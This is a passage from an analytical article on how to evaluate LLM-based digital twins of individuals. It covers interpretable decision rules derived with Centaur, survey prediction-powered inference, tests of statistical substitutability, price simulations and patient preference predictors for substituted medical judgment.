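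This combines prediction and explanation better than most work on digital twins, because the model describes one individual and people can understand how it works. Mattar says in the UC San Diego article that the approach can reveal "how individual brains actually learn to make decisions". Choices alone can't support that claim, because training selects a network for how well it predicts them, and a different process in the brain might produce the same choices. The network does supply a candidate rule, often one that nobody had thought of. This helps because tests can separate only the explanations researchers already have.

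The method also suits a narrow kind of behavior, in which a subject makes many similar choices among a few options and gets a clear result each time. Nobody has a comparable record of Dorota answering hundreds of questions about traffic charges and learning after each one whether she was right.

### Using Centaur to improve a simple rule

A model that nobody can interpret may still help researchers find a rule they understand. Centaur's developers tried this with an experiment in which people chose between two products using positive or negative ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others.

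They first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason step by step, to explain the participants' choices. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The developers turned this into a mathematical model and compared it with Centaur using the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the probability the model gives to the choices people made. Lower is better. The suggested rule scored 181.7, which beat the three rules from the original study, but Centaur scored 72.5. Many choices that the rule failed to predict were therefore predictable.

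The developers then looked at the ten choices on which Centaur had the largest advantage. In all of them, the participant had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because, it seemed, a more reliable expert preferred it. This suggested that people take reliability into account even when there is no tie. The new rule gives each product a score:

score = σ × reliability score + (1 − σ) × number of positive ratings

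In the reliability score, a positive rating from the best expert counts as 1, and positive ratings from the next three count as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the second and third experts like product B. The original rule picks B, by two ratings to one. If σ, the weight on the reliability score, is 0.9, the new rule gives A a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 and B a score of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.875, so it predicts A. The new rule, which anyone can read, had an AIC of 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

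This is good evidence that an opaque model can help explain behavior. The researchers used Centaur to find where their rule was failing, then worked out why.

The explanation is less certain than the improvement in fit. The new rule is mathematically a weighted sum of the experts' ratings, although its developers conclude that people combine two simple strategies instead of weighing and adding all the ratings. With σ at 0.9, the rule gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125. The rule it replaced used weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the result may show only that people favor the best expert more strongly than those weights allow. A mixture of two strategies and a single sum with the new weights would score each product identically, so people's choices can't distinguish them, but a record of which ratings people look at, and in what order, might.

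The developers also found the new rule by inspecting some of the choices they used to score it. The AIC penalizes extra parameters but does not correct for searching for a rule that fits, so the rule still needs to be tested on new participants.

### How a model represents one person

None of this explains what happens inside a language model when it simulates Dorota. To test for mechanistic fidelity, researchers would have to find the parts of the model that represent her late mornings and her brother's van, and measure how each affects the model's answer.

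Researchers who study the inside of language models have two main ways to look for such parts. One is to train a probe, a simple formula that reads a fact from the activations, such as whether Dorota's brother needs a van. But the persona already mentions the van, so the activations very likely contain some trace of it, and a successful probe wouldn't show that the model used the fact.

The other is to change the activations. A researcher could run the model with a persona in which the brother is a teacher who cycles to work, then copy the activations that represent his job into a run with Dorota's real persona. If the answer rises from 4 to 5, his job affected it. If it stays at 4, the model may have mentioned the van in its reasons without using it. As a control, the researcher could copy the activations for an unrelated fact, such as the color of his front door.

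Interpretability research on personas has mainly covered types and traits, such as a political leaning or a tendency to flatter, rather than the beliefs of one real person. It can help explain why a model slants its answers when it plays a conservative pensioner, but it doesn't show whether the model weighs a particular pensioner's reasons as she does. The main studies of digital twins, by Toubia, Park, Peng and their colleagues, judged the twins by their answers.

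Even a thorough study of a twin's activations would cover only the model, not the person. A researcher can delete the brother's van from the model and measure the effect, but can't delete it from Dorota's mind. She could say how she would answer if he sold it, but people may mispredict their own reactions. The best evidence would come from people whose circumstances actually change, with the researcher recording in advance how much the same change inside the twin shifts its answer.

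## Which kind of fidelity each use needs

Few people who use a digital twin need to know how it produces its predictions. A polling company only needs an average across many people. A hospital treating an unconscious patient needs to know what that patient would choose, and perhaps why. If evidence should match the claim, as Kim and Boggust argue, the company and the hospital need different tests.

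### Surveying fewer people

Suppose a company surveys 400 customers about how much they trust it, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average answer is 5.2. It also surveys the twins of 10,000 other customers, and the twins' average is 6.0. Pooling all 10,400 answers gives 5.97. The large sample makes this estimate look very precise, but if the twins are more trusting than the customers they model, the estimate is too high.

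Prediction-powered inference is a way to use the twins without trusting any of them individually. The company also runs twins of the 400 people it surveyed, then calculates

estimate = human average + λ × (twin average for the others − twin average for the people surveyed)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. If the twins of the surveyed customers average 5.9 and λ is 1, the estimate is 5.2 + (6.0 − 5.9), or 5.3. Twins that are 0.7 points too high for everyone do no harm, because the same error is in both twin averages and cancels out. The remaining difference of 0.1 suggests that the company happened to survey slightly less trusting customers than usual, so the estimate goes up a little.

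This adjustment helps only if the twins can tell which customers are more trusting. With the best choice of λ,

share of variance removed = r² / (1 + n/N)

where r is the correlation across people, n is the number of people surveyed and N is the number of additional twins. In the ideal case, with unlimited twins, the share is simply r². The correlation of about 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found would remove 4% of the variance, so 960 people would give as precise an estimate as 1,000. Their item on lack of control, with a correlation of 0.555, would remove 31%, and about 690 people would be enough. With only twice as many twins as people, that 31% falls to about a fifth.

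Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. The item-mean baseline was more accurate than the twins, but it would not save a single interview.

*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* applied the method to 68 questions from Twin-2K-500 and 133 from a 2024 American election survey. The best weight on the language model was zero for 26 of the Twin-2K-500 questions and 40 of the election questions. With equal numbers of respondents for every question, the predictions reduced the average squared error by only 3.6% for Twin-2K-500 and 1.5% for the election survey. The reductions rose to 11.4% and 10.5% when the researchers used each question's wording to forecast how much uncertainty the model would leave, then moved respondents to the questions where they expected the most.

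That uncertainty is (1 − r²) times the variance of people's answers, so when r is low, it is almost the same as the variance. A company could therefore probably get much of this gain without a language model, by asking more people the questions on which people disagree most.

### Statistical substitutability

In September 2026, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, proposed a standard for this use, which they call statistical substitutability. Twins meet it if a smaller group of people plus the twins gives a valid estimate at least as precise as the full group would. The study has four tests:

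- whether the twins reproduce the average result
- whether they predict which individuals are above or below that average
- whether this saves any participants in a study of realistic size
- whether a correction measured in one population still works in another

For the first three tests, Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, each comparing two versions of a question, and used the predictions Toubia and colleagues had released. Before calculating the correlation, they subtracted the average for each version from both the people's and the twins' answers. Otherwise the twins would have earned credit for predicting that one version raises everybody's answers. Five of the experiments show the range of results, with effects in standard deviations:

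| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation within each version | Most variance the twins could remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (the same outcomes described as gains or losses) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.0% |
| Proportion dominance (attention to the share saved, not the number) | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 | 6.7% |
| Myside bias (leniency toward one's own side) | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 | 2.9% |
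| Anchoring (answers drawn toward an irrelevant number) | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 | 0.0% |
| Sunk cost (the influence of money already spent) | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 | 0.0% |

The twins came close to the average effect in the framing experiment but barely predicted who would answer higher or lower than others. In the proportion dominance experiment, they got the direction of the effect wrong but ranked individuals better than in any other experiment. The median correlation was 0.028.

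The third test simulated studies that had reached only 90% of their planned participants and used twins to make up the rest. Making up that shortfall requires a correlation above about 0.32 (r² above 0.1), and the highest correlation was 0.26. None of the 500 simulated studies for each experiment succeeded.

In a smaller design, with 114 of the 128 planned participants, proportion dominance passed in 17.8% of runs. The estimated correlation had to exceed 0.33 to pass, so in these runs chance made the twins look better than they were. Variance in these runs fell by 2.9%, but it would have had to fall by about 11% to make up for the 14 missing participants.

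To test whether the twins did badly because their records had little to do with these puzzles, Wang and colleagues added a 2020 survey in which 1,056 Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. Each side thought the other was about twice as hostile as it was. Party membership is obviously relevant to these ratings, and the best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.222, but the largest reduction in variance was only 6.9%. Newer models came closer to the average results, but the newer of two Qwen models was slightly worse at ranking individuals.

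For the fourth test, the researchers used human answers from the 2020 survey to correct predictions for 1,387 participants in Twin-2K-500. With 500 human answers, the correction reduced the average gap between GPT-4.1-mini's predictions and the 2020 results from 46.6 points to 3.5. But nobody had asked the Twin-2K-500 participants these questions, so it is unknown whether the corrected figures are right for them.

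Twins would save more on questions closer to their records. The correlation of 0.590 that Kinzinger and Hartmann found in their German survey would allow a saving of up to 35%. But Wang and colleagues left the cost of collecting those records out of their calculations. A 4% saving will hardly cover the cost of asking each person 500 questions unless the company reuses the same twins many times.

A company that only wants to drop the weakest of 20 ideas before a real study needs less fidelity. The twins' average answers just have to put the ideas in roughly the right order. Wang and colleagues accept that twins may be useful for such early screening.

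### Trying out a change

Aaru, Simile and Expected Parrot sell simulated reactions to products, prices and marketing messages, according to Deng and colleagues. Customers of such services usually want to know what will happen if they change something, and a simulation that matches past behavior well can still predict that poorly.

Suppose a café with 1,000 regular customers is thinking of raising the price of a sandwich from $4 to $5. It tries two sets of AI twins of those customers, and one set matches current sales perfectly.

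| | Buyers at $4 | Buyers at $5 | Revenue at $4 | Revenue at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 600 | 450 | $2,400 | $2,250 |
| Twins that match current sales | 600 | 580 | $2,400 | $2,900 |
| Twins that overestimate sales | 700 | 550 | $2,800 | $2,750 |

The twins that match current sales would persuade the café to raise the price and lose money. The others are wrong by 100 buyers at both prices, but they correctly predict that 150 people will stop buying and that revenue will fall. In general,

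error in the predicted effect = error after the change − error before it

so a constant error does no harm, while a perfect fit before the change offers no protection.

In the sunk cost experiment, the twins responded strongly to the change in the question, but in the opposite direction from people. Twins that get the direction right may still greatly exaggerate the effect, as Park and colleagues' twins did.

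The café could test its twins on price changes it has already made, as long as the model wasn't trained on records of the results. An even better test would be to record the twins' predictions, then change the price at a few randomly chosen branches. The twins could pass either test without thinking like customers. But if the café next makes a different kind of change, such as replacing the sandwich with a cheaper one, past success with prices is weak evidence that the twins will predict the result, unless their responses depend on the same considerations as the customers'.

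Targeting individuals requires more evidence because the café has to know which customers will respond, not just how many. It can't observe the same customer at both prices at once, but it can use the twins' predictions to split customers into a more price-sensitive half and a less sensitive half, then offer each price to a random part of each half. If the higher price loses 25% of customers in the first half and 5% in the second, the predictions reflect a real difference between people, even though the café hasn't verified any single prediction.

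*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) used twins to choose messages for people trying to quit smoking. The best twins predicted the exact rating on a five-category scale 45% to 49% of the time, and put messages in the right order 66% to 75% of the time. The order matters more for this use because the program only has to pick a good message. Messages that language models picked received higher ratings than randomly chosen ones.

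But random choice is an easy standard to beat. Sending everyone the message with the highest average rating might also beat it, without any twins. The ratings measure how effective people think a message is, so only a trial that tracks participants' behavior could show whether the chosen messages help them stop smoking.

### Predicting what a patient would want

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes the P4 to help relatives meet the standard of substituted judgment, under which they should choose what the patient would have chosen. The paper introduces the proposal with the case of a 26-year-old woman who has severe brain damage and is still in a vegetative state six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors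 to continue feeding her through a tube.

Annette Rid and David Wendler earlier proposed predicting a patient's wishes from a large public survey and facts such as the patient's age and gender. The P4 would instead be a language model fine-tuned on material about the individual, such as emails, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. Earp and colleagues want it to predict which treatment the woman would choose, how she would want others to decide for her, and how certain she would be.

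Supporters argue that a predictor of patients' treatment preferences would not have to be very accurate to be useful, because relatives make so many mistakes. When it is medically unclear which treatment is best, relatives do only slightly better than chance. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, put relatives' overall error rate at about a third. Discussing the patient's wishes in advance may not make relatives much more accurate, according to research described in *I Wish I Knew*. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so no predictor is likely to be right every time.

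The closest test so far is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographics, one on information likely to be in medical records, and one on richer personal information. The best model was 70.6% accurate, and all three predicted participants' preferences more accurately than their partners did.

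Since demographic facts were enough to predict more accurately than the partners did, the result supports Rid and Wendler's original idea at least as much as a personalized one. The 70.6% accuracy should also be compared with the share of participants who wanted resuscitation. If 70% did, a model that predicted "yes" for everyone would do about as well.

Language models have had mixed results. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 predict which of two donor kidneys a patient would choose. It was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient and 80.0% after seeing five, so the four extra choices helped only a little. A statistical model fitted to real patients' choices generated the 605 artificial patients in the study, and real people may follow its formula less closely.

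*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested language models on the moral question of which of two patients should receive a kidney. Showing the models 20 of a respondent's earlier decisions produced little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted 82% of that respondent's other choices, so the examples contained enough information about the individual, but the language models didn't use it well.

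None of these systems is the P4 as its inventors described it. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues report that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They propose comparing its predictions with healthy people's answers about hypothetical illnesses. Where possible, researchers would also follow people who are close to losing the ability to decide, since people may choose differently when the illness is real.

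### Whether a proxy needs the patient's reasons

Some philosophers think that using even a very accurate predictor could wrong a patient. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares the problem to a legal puzzle in which a blue bus hits Jane's car and one company owns 99% of the blue buses in her city. Most American courts would not find the company liable on this figure alone, although it seems very likely that the company owned the bus. They want evidence about the particular bus, such as a witness's testimony.

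Sharadin then imagines a hospital that ignores a patient's written refusal of palliative care because 99.94% of similar people want it. Nobody has proposed using a predictor this way, but the example shows that the objection does not depend on the predictor being inaccurate. People are sometimes mistaken about their own preferences, so the statistic could in principle be more reliable than the document, and many would still say the hospital had wronged the patient.

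One explanation is that the hospital treats the patient's preferences as a product of age, gender and education, when they came from the patient's own reasons. Sharadin is more inclined to think the objection rests on a confusion. A dinner guest might bring wine because he knows that his host listens to public radio and that such listeners tend to prefer wine to beer. He only wants to bring something she will enjoy, and he isn't assuming that the radio made her like wine or that she never thought about it. If he just says "I know you listen to public radio", she may feel insulted, but a fuller explanation should remove the insult. Sharadin concludes only that anyone troubled by bare statistics in court should be troubled by them in a hospital too.

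Earp and colleagues reply that the P4 would use evidence about the particular patient. This is a good answer if the model uses that evidence. But a P4 could make little use of a woman's emails and predict what women of her age usually want, much as Peng and colleagues' twins seemed to rely on demographic facts. Researchers could check by swapping records between patients of the same age, gender and background. If the predictions stay the same, the personal material isn't affecting them.

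Designers must also decide which personal material should count. In *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions* (2019), Sharadin points out that reasonable models may include different facts and weight them differently. One P4 might rely mostly on medical questionnaires and another mostly on emails, and they could predict different preferences for the same patient even if they were equally accurate on average.

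A stricter standard requires whoever decides to act on the patient's own reasons. Earp and colleagues attribute a strong version to the philosopher Stephen John, who would allow only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient would have considered. Two other critics, Starke and Jox, argue that applying a patient's reasoning requires a shared history with that person, which a P4 would not have.

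Earp and colleagues answer that nobody holds relatives to this standard. If a husband remembers his wife saying she would refuse a feeding tube, doctors normally accept this even if he never learned why. Many patients can't explain their preferences anyway.

This reply works best when the patient has already spoken about the decision at hand. A P4 would be most useful when she hasn't, and then the right prediction may depend on her reasons for past choices. Suppose a man once refused dialysis because the clinic was two hours away. A model given only the refusal will predict that he would also refuse a machine at home, while a daughter who knows about the journey will predict that he'd accept it. So even someone who cares only about getting the right answer has a practical case for requiring a predictor to use the patient's reasons.

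Average accuracy can also hide which people a model gets wrong. If 90 of 100 similar patients want comfort care and 10 want every possible treatment, predicting comfort care for all 100 is 90% accurate but wrong for all 10 in the minority. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, raises this concern about patients whose wishes are unusual for their age or gender or whose backgrounds are rare in the training data.

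Patients may also care how others work out their wishes. For example, someone might not want a computer to infer them from old social media posts. Earp and colleagues would make the P4 voluntary and let people exclude material. They also cite evidence that only 21.8% of patients still give priority to their family's involvement once they learn how often relatives don't know what they want.

Relatives' errors are a good reason to offer families a second opinion from a model, but a weaker reason to let the model decide. A family can ask a daughter how she knows what her father wants, whereas a language model can write an equally confident answer whether or not its prediction has much support, a danger Earp and colleagues acknowledge.

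### Delegates and clones of real people

Sim and colleagues let 15 people aged 40 or over train such a proxy for themselves, using a GPT-4o prototype called ACPAgent. Participants told the agent their preferences, then considered whether they would want resuscitation in five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives disagreeing. The agent agreed with them 86.7% of the time, which is 65 of 75 decisions if everyone made all five.

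The workshop used imagined illnesses, so its results are evidence about a prototype, not about a proxy in clinical use. The agreement rate also needs a baseline. Most people probably want resuscitation during a treatable infection, and many don't in their final weeks, so a model with no information about the individual might also score high. And the rate counts all errors equally, although resuscitating someone who didn't want it is a very different mistake from letting someone die who wanted to be resuscitated.

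Some participants wanted the agent only to help them think, while others imagined it as a legal proxy or as a proxy whose decisions a human would have to approve. NUS Medicine's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, now describes the P4 as a "patient co-pilot" that suggests treatments to fit a person's priorities and shows which values led to each suggestion. A patient who is awake can reject a bad suggestion, so this use can tolerate more errors than a proxy for someone who is unconscious.

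Other imitations are meant to answer as a particular person would. Earp and colleagues describe a model, fine-tuned on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that gave answers to new questions convincingly similar to his own. Convincing similarity is a sensible test for an exhibit or a teaching tool, but a poor one for a clone that makes commitments in someone's name, because a familiar style can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

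A delegate that acts repeatedly needs a much lower error rate than one that answers a single question. If it makes the right decision 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 20 decisions in a row right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Evaluators should therefore test whether it hands back the decisions it is likely to get wrong. They should also ask people what they wanted, since a delegate that perfectly predicts a man's takeaway orders may be repeating a habit he is trying to break.

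### The minimum evidence for each use

| Use | Minimum evidence | Error that a high accuracy score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Screening ideas before a real study | Average predictions put past ideas in roughly the right order | The twins rate every idea about right but can't separate good ones from bad ones |
| Surveying fewer people | A useful correlation across people on the same question, measured in the same population | The twins give everyone the average answer and save no interviews |
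| Testing a policy, price or product | Predicted effects match the measured effects of similar changes | The twins fit current behavior but respond wrongly to the change |
| Choosing a message or offer for each person | Better results in a randomized trial than giving everyone the most popular option | The twins have learned only what most people like |
| Advising on an unconscious patient's treatment | Better accuracy than the most common choice and than relatives, including for unusual patients, and predictions that depend on the patient's own record | The model is wrong for nearly everyone who differs from their group |
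| Acting as someone's delegate | Agreement with decisions the person made without seeing the delegate's, with serious errors counted separately | The delegate handles routine decisions well and makes rare, costly mistakes |
| Explaining how a person decides | Evidence about the process, such as what the person looks up and how changes inside the model affect its answer | The model reaches the right answers by a different process |
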